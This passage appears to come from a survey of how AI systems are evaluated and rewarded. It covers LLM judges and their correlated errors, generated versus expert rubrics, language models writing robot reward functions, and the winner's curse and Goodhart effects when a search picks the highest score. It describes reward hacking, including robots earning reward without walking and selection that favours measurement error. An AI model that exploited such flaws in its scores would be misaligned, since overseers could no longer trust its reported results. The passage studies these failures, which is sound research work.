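In the example, the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one point in P becomes almost five points in g. Jain and colleagues fitted these quantities for all the judges together. Using human labels for five of the advice-writing models, they estimated how often each model's advice was valid to within 1.2 points, while the worst individual judge was off by 17.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects judges' scores in a similar way and shows that the corrected score can be more precise than one from human labels alone, especially when the judge is accurate and about half the answers are right.

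The correction assumes that a and b stay the same for systems nobody has labelled, so Collins's point about substitutes applies here too. The assumption may hold roughly for a new model that writes similar advice. It is much less safe in a search, which tends to select for a judge's mistakes just as it selects for the errors in a formula for F.

The labels do not always come from people either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 folders of code. People scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39. For those 39, agreement with the labels meant agreement with another model. The paper acknowledges this weakness. Having people score more folders would be expensive, which was the reason for using a judge.

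### Altering the answer

Researchers can get a known signal more easily by changing an answer in a way that should change the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) does this with scientific claims. In an invented example, a trial suggests that a drug may reduce pain in adults. Rewriting the claim in a more formal style should not change the judge's verdict, but changing "may reduce" to "reduces" should lower it, because the evidence no longer supports the claim.

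The researchers tested seven judges in four subject areas and relied on human annotators to decide whether an edit made the claim overreach. The judges gave graded scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts using cut-offs chosen so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. At those cut-offs, the verdict correctly stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of edits that made the claim overreach.

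A judge that gave every claim the same verdict would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second, so consistency alone is not evidence of construct validity. All seven judges were worse at detecting stronger commitment, such as a missing "may", than wider scope, such as "patients" in place of "adults".

Chen and colleagues also found that a simple program using only surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets, including 67.4% of the human votes collected for MT-Bench. In ordinary calibration, a judge can therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing what they were asked to assess. Surface features help less with matched edits, because the two versions differ in little besides the point being tested. A tester could apply the same method to robots by rendering the kettle task twice with identical hand movements, once with water flowing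 and once without, and checking whether the judge's score changes.

Some failures depend more on what the judge is given than on how capable it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that answered a question about building costs by saying that its sources gave no figure. A judge found no fault with the answer when it received nothing else, but when it also received the sources, it found that one of them contained a price range.

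In another of their experiments, a model revised its answers after reading comments from a judge that had not received the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas it rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without any comments. For a robot, the judge's missing information might be the force on a patient's arm, which video does not show.

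### Judging safety research

Labels are harder to obtain when experts disagree about what is good. Researchers who hope to automate AI safety work need models that can tell promising proposals from poor ones, often years before anyone knows which would have succeeded. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduces a test of this ability. Experienced researchers compared safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence.

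Estimated human agreement is 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error of a score near 50% is about five points, so this result is only about two standard errors above guessing.

Even a high score would show only that a model agrees with these researchers, because the only standard in TASTE is the preference of experienced people. TASTE has no equivalent of a proof checker, which can confirm a theorem. Discussing a disagreement can correct an oversight or lead people to adopt a colleague's mistake, and the agreement figure doesn't show which happened.

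*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) has models compare two versions of the same experiment rather than two different proposals. One version comes from a published machine-learning paper, and the other adds a planted flaw, such as giving one of the compared methods more tuning than the other. The typical edit changes 2% of the text. A model has to choose the sounder version in each of 1,858 pairs, and gets credit only if it does so in both orders. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded 77.9% of the time.

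The models sometimes preferred the flawed version because it sounded more specific or followed common practice. Their scores would be higher on a random set of flaws, since the researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy.

Models did most of the checks on the pairs, so people with graduate training in the field audited a sample and estimated that 86% of the pairs are valid. Planted flaws are a firmer standard than TASTE's preferences but a narrower one, because a proposal can be free of such flaws and still not be worth pursuing.

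### Errors in common

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several. This works well when their errors are independent. When n judges are equally noisy and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With r = 0.5, 14 judges are worth fewer than two, and no number of additional judges can bring the total above two. Language models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from one another's output, so positive correlations are to be expected.

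*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) measured how validation by LLMs affects a grammar test. Each item has two similar sentences, one of which the test's creators labeled acceptable. People usually agree with the label, but for 19 of the 348 English items, at most half of the human raters did. For example, one item treats "James is pleasant to flee from" as acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" as unacceptable, and only half the raters chose the first.

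Three models from different developers chose between the sentences in each item. They agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of items, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But individually they caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that people rejected, and their majority vote caught 11%. A single person caught 47%, though with more false alarms. The models had mostly chosen the answers given by the test's labels, which looks like accuracy when most labels are correct.

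Tang and Qu then gave the English items, and a larger French set, to ten other language models. Among items whose labels people supported, those the main judge model rejected were 18.9 percentage points harder for the ten models than those it accepted. Items that a single person rejected were only 13.7 points harder. So the judge tended to reject good items that other models got wrong. Deleting everything it rejected raised the ten models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random items left it unchanged. Cleaning up the test this way would therefore raise language models' scores without improving the models.

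Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between Stokes's solvents and Tswett's powder, which go wrong in different ways. In RDA, GPT-5 chose the policies and GPT-4.1 graded them. If both accept the same smooth but wrong movement, the high alignment score will repeat the error that the search exploited.

### How many labels a judge can save

Human labels can correct a judge's bias, but a useful judge should also reduce the number of labels needed. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of true labels required by more than half.

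The reason is easiest to see in a simple case, which rests on these assumptions:

- Every answer is right or wrong, and the aim is to estimate the fraction that are right.
- The answers with true labels are a random sample of all the answers.
- The judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.
- The judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers are, and the model is right more than half the time.
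- The judge is not so consistently wrong that reversing its verdicts would make it a good one.

The best estimate combines the judge's average verdict on all the answers with a correction from the labelled ones. For the same precision, it needs a fraction 1 − c² of the labels that would otherwise be necessary, where c is the correlation between verdict and truth. Suppose the model is wrong on a fraction q of answers and the judge on a fraction e. The judge's errors do the least harm if it catches every wrong answer and only rejects some right ones. In that best case,

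c² = q(1 − q − e) / ((1 − q)(q + e))

If e equals q, this becomes (1 − 2q) / (2 − 2q), which is always less than one half. A larger e makes it smaller still. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, an evaluation that would have needed 1,000 true labels needs at least this many with a judge's help:

| Judge's error rate | True labels still needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 556 |
| 5% | 370 |
| 1% | 101 |

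Real judges usually do worse than this, because they also miss wrong answers. In the programming example, the judge approved 96% of valid advice and rejected 25% of invalid advice, and 7.5% of all advice was invalid. At those rates, the judge is right 90.7% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% of advice that is valid. Using it would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to only about 942. Dorner and colleagues likewise found that savings in practice are smaller than their limit allows.

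A judge that is much more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This advantage shrinks as the graded model improves. A robot that fails one time in a hundred, for example, needs a judge that errs less often than that. For the newest models, there may be no better judge available. Their developers then still need at least half as many true labels as they would without a judge, and those labels must come from something other than a similar model.

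## The task description as the specification

A judge model that watches a robot push a box uses the task description to determine what counts as pushing it. In some systems, language models use the description to write both the reward function and F, the measure that picks the winner. Since no person writes F or watches the robot, the standard of success has to come from the description and the model's interpretation of it.

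### From words to a reward

Early systems translated the task description only into a reward. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote a template for describing a robot's movements, with blanks for choices and numbers, and a set of simple reward terms, such as the gap between the robot's height and a target height. GPT-4 fills in the template from the user's instruction, then sets the targets and weights of the reward terms to match. A planning program finds movements that score well, without a training run. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a system that chose from a fixed set of skills.

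Some of the instructions barely describe movement. One kind requires the robot to face where the sun rises or sets, and others resemble commands to a dog, such as to sit or roll over. GPT-4 has to supply the compass direction and what a dog does when told to sit.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write the whole reward as code from an instruction and a summary of the objects in the simulator. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as, or better than, those trained on rewards written by experts. The standard of success came from outside the instruction. The benchmark defined it for the manipulation tasks, and the researchers judged the six walking and jumping tasks by watching videos.

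A task description can leave important details unspecified. An instruction to open a cabinet doesn't specify whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door, although pulling the edge is more likely to cause damage. When a simulated four-legged robot called Ant learned to "lie down", the user wanted its torso the other way up. The user typed a correction, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the next policy lay down as the user wanted.

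### A model that writes its own measure

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that needs neither the user's correction nor a formula for F. It starts from a written objective, which for the humanoid is "Make the humanoid run forward as fast as possible", and a system description, which lists what the robot can sense, how it can move and when an attempt ends.

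A language model writes eight reward functions from these texts. The system trains a policy on each and records the trained robots' movements as tables of numbers. A planner, a language model prompted to reason step by step, then considers what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measure of it. A coder turns the measure into a program, runs it on the tables, and writes a second program that ranks the candidates. The planner and coder repeat this to make three separate "analysers", which each vote for their top candidate. The winning reward function and its measurements go back to the model that writes the rewards, and the cycle continues for five rounds. Because the system creates its analysers only once, a mistaken measure would misdirect the whole search, just as a mistaken F would.

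Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five tasks with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and ran *Eureka* ten times for comparison. They wrote a metric for each task, which *Eureka* used as F during its search but LEARN-Opt did not have. They then trained four new policies on each final reward and scored them with the same metrics. The "original" reward in the table came with the simulator.

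| Task and human metric | Original | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | *Eureka*, average run | *Eureka*, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared angle error × 1000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 4.52 |
| Hover: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
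| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The average runs of LEARN-Opt and *Eureka* both did worse than the original reward on every task. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the original on every task except the humanoid. Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running the system many times and keeping the best result.

### Where the human metrics return

Someone who follows this advice ends up with ten rewards and has to pick one. Cardenoso and Caarls chose using their own metrics, which a user of LEARN-Opt is not supposed to need. A user who picks at random can expect the average result, an ant that runs at 5.30 instead of 8.07.

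A good best-of-ten result mostly requires the runs to vary. The ant's ten results had a standard deviation of 2.50, and ten draws from a normal distribution with that mean and spread would have an expected maximum of about 9.1. This variation helps only if someone can identify the best run. The analysers could perhaps vote on the ten finalists, but each run generates its own analysers, and the published comparison doesn't test this. The best run's score is also probably slightly too high, because the same four training runs were used both to choose the run and to score it.

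Another experiment supplied the missing human metrics in place of the analysers and left the rest of the system unchanged. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and its standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and the cabinet barely changed, and the pole got slightly worse. So on at least two tasks, the model's own measures either led the system to choose worse candidates or gave the reward writer less useful feedback.

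Human metrics influenced the design of the system too. To decide how many analysers to use, Cardenoso and Caarls took 150 sets of finished candidates for the ant, humanoid and cabinet tasks and counted how often the vote and their metrics produced the same winner. Agreement rose as they added analysers, up to three, and fell when each analyser used more measures, so they chose three analysers with one measure each.

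The cabinet objective is only "Open the cabinet door", but the system description adds that the drawer counts as open beyond 0.35 and labels the two outcomes "Success" and "Failure". The human metric counts the steps on which the opening is at least 0.35. For the pole, the description defines upright as an angle of zero, and the metric is the squared difference from zero. Cardenoso and Caarls compiled these descriptions from public documentation and the simulator's source code. They think *Eureka* did badly on the cabinet because the code it worked from didn't connect well with the objective. If so, part of LEARN-Opt's lead on that task comes from people having written a better description.

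A small model still turned a sentence and a manual into measures that led some runs to good policies, without a person writing F for the search. But the experiment doesn't show that the system can identify those runs. The tasks were also unusually easy to measure, since "as fast as possible" is almost a metric already. They are standard benchmarks with public code, so the model may have learned the usual metrics in training, a possibility that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* raises about its own tests. And if the planner and the researchers both choose average forward speed for the humanoid, their agreement is not evidence about whether it should leap.

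### Written principles and rubrics

Developers of language models face the same problem with answers that no program can check. In Constitutional AI the written principles are general. The original version had sixteen about harmlessness, and the judge model applied one, chosen at random, to each pair of answers. A rubric is usually more specific, with criteria for a single question. A general criterion might require the answer to include all the relevant clinical facts, which the judge would have to know, while a specific one might require the right dose of a painkiller for a patient who weighs 50 kilograms.

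Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists directly as reward functions:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Each c is 1 if a judge model finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is a weight. The weights are 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the essential one earns 1.9/2.9, or about 66% of the full reward. Somebody has to decide whether that is too generous, just as somebody had to choose the penalty on a robot's violent movements. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, which worked better overall.

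They tested the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics by physicians. All the scores below come from the physicians' rubrics, but the models trained on different rewards:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
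| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as physician-written ones when the model had a good reference answer to work from. Without one, they did no better than a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the medical knowledge in the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of general criteria for every question, but it did worse than question-specific rubrics because it missed what particular questions required.

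### How closely generated rubrics match expert ones

Often there is no reference answer, so a model has to work out the criteria from the question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this by changing the rubric and keeping the judge the same. It has 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, and rubrics that experts wrote without seeing the answers. Gemini 3 Pro chose the preferred answer 60.4% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.5% with the experts'. Across seven models, the gap ranged from 22 to 28 points. Sampling more rubrics or revising them hardly helped. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or more polished.

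The generated rubrics tended to miss requirements that a question implied but did not state. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from one format to another in all cases. The experts' rubric required the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases was unrealistic. The generated rubric instead required particular software libraries, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would earn over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts wanted the answer to ask for the rate, but the generated rubric checked the arithmetic and favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

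The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered 53.8% of the experts' criteria, and it started from general criteria that people had selected. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists. These extra criteria aren't necessarily bad. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model drew rubrics for research plans from published papers, and experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. But such ratings can't show which criteria are missing.

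Knowing what a task description leaves out often takes experience with the field or with the people asking. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) attributes the advantage of expert rubrics partly to experts' ability to infer what a user wants. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics for health questions captured some of the broad intent but not the detailed clinical criteria. Creative writing may be different. In *Writer-R1* (2026), for three versions of the DeepSeek model, answers revised with a small model's criteria scored at least as well as those revised with human-curated criteria.

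Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to improve rubrics without human labels. For each criterion, their program calculates the share of a stronger model's answers that pass, minus the share of a weaker model's answers that pass. It picks the draft rubric with the highest average difference, adds criteria to cover gaps, and deletes any criterion whose difference is below −0.10. The finished rubrics ranked eight models' answers with an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.39 for the best rival method. (Rubrics by two different experts would not agree perfectly either.)

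This method relies on the stronger model's answers being better. They usually are, but suppose the stronger model is more likely than the weaker one to invent an interest rate. It would then score lower on a criterion that requires asking for the rate, and the program might delete that criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

Training also demands more of a rubric than ranking does, because answers change to satisfy it. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, using GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions. They had the model edit each answer as little as possible to pass every criterion in a generated rubric, then counted the expert criteria it newly passed, minus those it newly failed. Rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B produced no improvement on the expert criteria,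 and rubrics by Claude Opus 5 produced a small one. However, edits that made answers fail the generated rubrics substantially lowered the expert scores. The generated rubrics were fairly good at detecting a decline but poor as targets, which is how a reward function uses them.

Yet training on generated rubrics can work. A model with nine billion parameters scored 20.5% higher on physicians' criteria after training on Tkachenko and colleagues' rubrics. The models' different starting points probably explain the difference. A small model's answers lack many things that a stronger model would think to list in a rubric, while GPT-5.6 Terra's answers probably include most of them already. Its answers still lack mainly the things that experts thought of and the models did not.

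People and models can also both contribute to a rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that training on human rubrics beat training on generated ones on seven of nine measures. Results improved further when new criteria drawn from comparing pairs of answers were added to the human rubrics during training.

### What the running instruction leaves out

"Make the humanoid run forward as fast as possible" specifies a kind of movement, a direction and an aim. Among the things it leaves out are:

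- **Posture.** Should the torso stay upright, and what should the arms do?
- **Safety.** May the robot fall at the finish, or knock over someone in its way?
- **Wear.** How much strain may it put on its joints? The fastest gait over 100 metres might break an ankle before 200.
- **Conditions.** On what ground should it be fast, and may it take advantage of errors in the simulator?

A coach who shouted these words at a sprinter wouldn't mention any of this, because the sprinter already knows it. When a model writes the reward and the measure, this knowledge has to come from its training data. People wrote most of that data, so the model's assumptions about running come from how people have used the word in training manuals, novels and injury reports.

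But the same data also include reinforcement learning code, where making a simulated humanoid run has long meant rewarding its forward speed. A planner that proposes average forward speed is following this usage correctly, and a prompt full of joint torques and observation lists presumably makes this usage the more likely of the two.

Models also learn from one another's output and judgments. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a system trained on AI feedback optimises another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. If the first model's judgments leave out wear on the joints, a second model trained on them is unlikely to account for it.

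A longer description would help. The designers could add that the robot should stay upright and avoid straining its joints. But they would then need to say how upright it should be and how much strain is too much, and the model would have to interpret those answers too.

### Rules that need interpreting

Wittgenstein discussed this difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher asks a pupil to continue a series by adding 2, and the pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. Any explanation the teacher gives is another instruction that the pupil could take in an unexpected way. If we can follow a rule only by interpreting it, and each interpretation is itself a rule that needs interpreting, we never get as far as acting.

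Saul Kripke sharpened the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

You should then answer 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so your past answers don't show which one you meant. You might recall learning to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

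The dependence of one rule on another is a real problem, even if nobody takes quus seriously as a proposal about arithmetic, and it appears in Zhang and colleagues' results. Even with the experts' rubrics, the judges chose the wrong answer about 15% of the time at best. One rubric marked complete, ready-to-use code as a must-have. The judge noted that an answer lacked it, then chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. In another case both answers met every criterion, so the judge used a consideration outside the rubric to decide. The experts could add rules about must-haves and ties, but the judge would have to apply those rules as well.

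Writing the reward function as computer code does not end the regress. The simulator runs the code in only one way, which settles which number the robot receives but not whether the code is a correct reading of the sentence. *Eureka*'s reversed penalty on spinning, for example, ran without any error. Kripke similarly argued that whether a calculating machine's output is a malfunction depends on what its designer meant it to compute.

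### Dispositions

One reply to Kripke is that to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum. You would have said 125, not 5, so you meant plus. Kripke objected that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so our dispositions don't cover all of addition. His more important objection was that the reply can't account for mistakes. Some people regularly forget to carry a digit. If their dispositions determine what they mean, they are correctly computing a function other than addition.

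Defenders of the reply usually appeal to what people would answer in ideal conditions, with enough time, memory and attention. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that nobody could spell out these conditions without already relying on facts about what people mean.

A language model's dispositions are much easier to study than a person's. Anyone with access can enter the same sentence a thousand times and count the responses, which gives a good estimate of how the model tends to interpret it. But that tendency can still be mistaken. The generated rubric for the savings question favoured an invented interest rate, and even if a model wrote that rubric every time, a good answer still wouldn't invent a rate.

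If a model's dispositions settle what the task description means, the task also changes with the model. Cardenoso and Caarls tried LEARN-Opt with several language models, and the only version to beat the original reward on the humanoid used a slightly larger model for evaluation. The natural explanation is that the larger model wrote better measures, but this view rules that out, because each model would have been right about its own task.

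### Shared practice

Kripke's answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, is that nothing about a person considered alone makes her mean plus. We say she means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough and she accepts correction when they don't. Many scholars doubt that this was Wittgenstein's view. They point out that, right after stating the paradox, he calls it a misunderstanding and says we can grasp a rule without interpreting it. People show this grasp in what they actually treat as following or breaking the rule. On either reading, a rule has correct and incorrect applications because people share a practice, which they learn from examples and correction.

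This is fairly encouraging for language models. Text records much of how people use words, including many corrections, such as a coach telling someone that he is hopping rather than running. If using a word as others do is enough for people to count as understanding it, we need a good reason to ask more of a model. On this view, it is sensible to rely on a model in familiar cases, such as telling a dog to sit, where GPT-4 interprets the instruction well enough.

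But a practice also needs people who can object. Xie and colleagues' user could look at the Ant and say that it was upside down. LEARN-Opt instead has three analysers vote, all written by one model. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Extra copies can expose a misprint, but not a false story. Similarly, a vote can overrule an analyser that happened to get a bad measure, which may be why three analysers agreed with the human metrics more often than one did, but it can't correct an error that all three share.

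Sometimes the practice of using a word doesn't settle whether it applies. Wittgenstein also imagined a chair that vanishes and reappears, and asked whether we have rules for deciding if it is really a chair. We don't, because we never have to decide this about ordinary chairs. People also haven't had to decide whether a gait that no human body could perform counts as running, so no amount of text contains their verdict. A search for speed is much more likely than everyday life to produce such a gait. The designers would then have to look at the robot, think about what they want it for, and decide. A model might predict their decision well, but the decision itself would determine whether the prediction was correct.

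## How high scores compare with intended behaviour

A score from a formula, a person or a model measures what the designers wanted with some error. The harm this error does depends on both its size and which policies it favours.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose again that a policy's fitness score F is its true quality V plus an error e, where V and e are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because quality and error vary equally, the best estimate of V for a policy with score F is F/2. One *Eureka* search trains 80 policies. Among 80 policies that fit these assumptions, the highest score is about 3.4 on average, of which about half is quality and half is error.

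| Policies compared | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's true quality if F had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 80 | 3.43 | 1.72 | 2.43 |
| 400 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.97 |

The gap between the winner's score and its quality is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a general formula for it:

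average overestimate = m × √(s² × (1 − λ))

Here s² is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the variance in F that comes from true quality, and m is the average highest value among as many standard normal draws as there are policies. With 80 policies, m is 2.43, so if s² is 1 and λ is 0.5, the overestimate is 1.72.

Selection still helps a great deal. A policy picked at random has an average quality of 0, and the winner among 80 gets 71% of the benefit that selecting by a perfect score would give. A longer search finds a better policy, even though its score is further from its true quality. In a real search, the candidates aren't independent because each round builds on the last winner, but the same reasoning applies to each choice. Using F to choose a policy is therefore sensible in this example, but reporting F as the result would overstate the real gain by a factor of two.

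*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

Luck is also part of e, and more testing reduces it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, it was only 1 to 5 points higher. More testing does not correct for anything the formula for F omits.

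### When a longer search does harm

These results depend on the bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. An error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so a policy with an extreme score probably has good quality as well as a large error. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions. In Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, for example, an error of 10 is two-thirds as likely as an error of 9. An enormous error alone can then account for an extreme score.

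In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied policies that score above some threshold. They proved that if the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of these policies approaches the average for all policies as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

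Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed picking the highest-scoring of N candidates when quality has an upper limit, in *Whether or Where?*. With normally distributed errors in the score, increasing N keeps improving the winner. With errors from the Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, the improvement levels off. With t-distributed errors, the winner eventually becomes no better than a random pick. If poor candidates have larger errors than good ones, even normal errors can make the winner worse than a random pick. In one simulation of this kind, where increasing N eventually made the winner worse, the score still had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so an ordinary check of the ranking might well have passed it.

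It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Gui and colleagues found few such failures in real sets of language model answers, all in code generation. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models looked mostly light-tailed, although they doubt that the errors in such models are independent of quality.

A score with a fixed maximum, such as a success rate, can't have enormous errors. It can still fail if a rare, poor behaviour happens to score highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

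| Output | How often it appears | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across random outputs, score and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88. The average acceptability of a random output is 0.74. Picking the highest-scoring of four outputs raises the average to 0.84, because the output picked is usually A. Picking the highest-scoring of 80 lowers it to 0.50, because C appears in about 80% of such sets and is always picked when it does. The correlation does not reveal this drop, since C is too rare to affect it much.

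### Comparing the search methods

Checking whether reward searches select policies like C requires looking at the policies with the highest scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does this as part of a wider comparison of methods. Its framework, BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), describes each method in a short configuration file with settings for each stage of the reward design loop. Methods that share a step also share the code for it, so differences in their results are less likely to come from incidental details such as tie-breaking.

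BIRD includes 14 published methods, and the researchers compared six of them on 21 tasks from four suites. In Meta-World a robot arm handles objects on a table, and in MuJoCo simple simulated bodies hop, swim, balance or reach. Assistax has a robot arm that helps a patient, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid that should walk or crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. *REvolve*, with a score in place of its human evaluators, did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did best. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

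The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of the search
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the fitness score
- evaluating the saved policy that had earned the most under its own reward

Most of the others had no clear benefit, including tips on writing rewards and access to the environment's source code. Some may help a little, since nine tasks are too few to detect a small effect. A change to the fitness score was among the few that clearly mattered, unlike many refinements of the search.

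The paper divides methods into supervised ones, which use the benchmark's score during the search, and unsupervised ones, which never see it. RDA, which relies on a judge model, was the only unsupervised method of the six. (In these experiments, the supervised methods actually ranked candidates by the reference reward, except on Meta-World, where they used the benchmark's success signal.)

Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations and arrived at ERA-U, which adds five design choices. ERA-U ranks candidates by the judge model's rating of task completion. ERA-S differs only in ranking them by the reference reward. Across all the tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, though the researchers claim a clear lead over *REvolve* only for ERA-S. So a search can get high benchmark scores without access to them, but access to a coded reward still seems to help.

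However, ERA-U was not entirely independent of the benchmark. Its searches never used the score, but the researchers compared the 24 configurations by their success on four Meta-World tasks. The ranking of methods stayed the same when they left out every task used in development, so ERA-U did not merely fit those tasks, although the ranking still compares methods only by benchmark score.

Comparing the reward functions themselves was a poor substitute for watching the robots. The researchers measured how far each search's best reward was from the expert's reference reward, on a scale where 0 means both have the same best policies and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World the distances were about 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. The distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark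 score, so a reward that resembled the expert's was no more likely to train a successful policy.

### What two people saw

Two of the BIRD study's authors watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot achieved the task (completion) and, for 214 of the clips, whether it did so in the way they expected (naturalness). The table compares the completion ratings with the scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

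| Suite | Average score | Average completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The weak correlations in the last two rows have different explanations. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the score. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right place, so the score was based on better information. On HumanoidBench, the raters were harsher than the score, because robots earned reward for moving forward upright without doing anything the raters would call walking. The HumanoidBench ratings were also so uniformly low that a strong correlation with any score was unlikely. A low correlation therefore doesn't show whether the score or the raters are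 wrong.

The two raters agreed more on completion (a correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54), but they both rated only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so there was little to disagree about.

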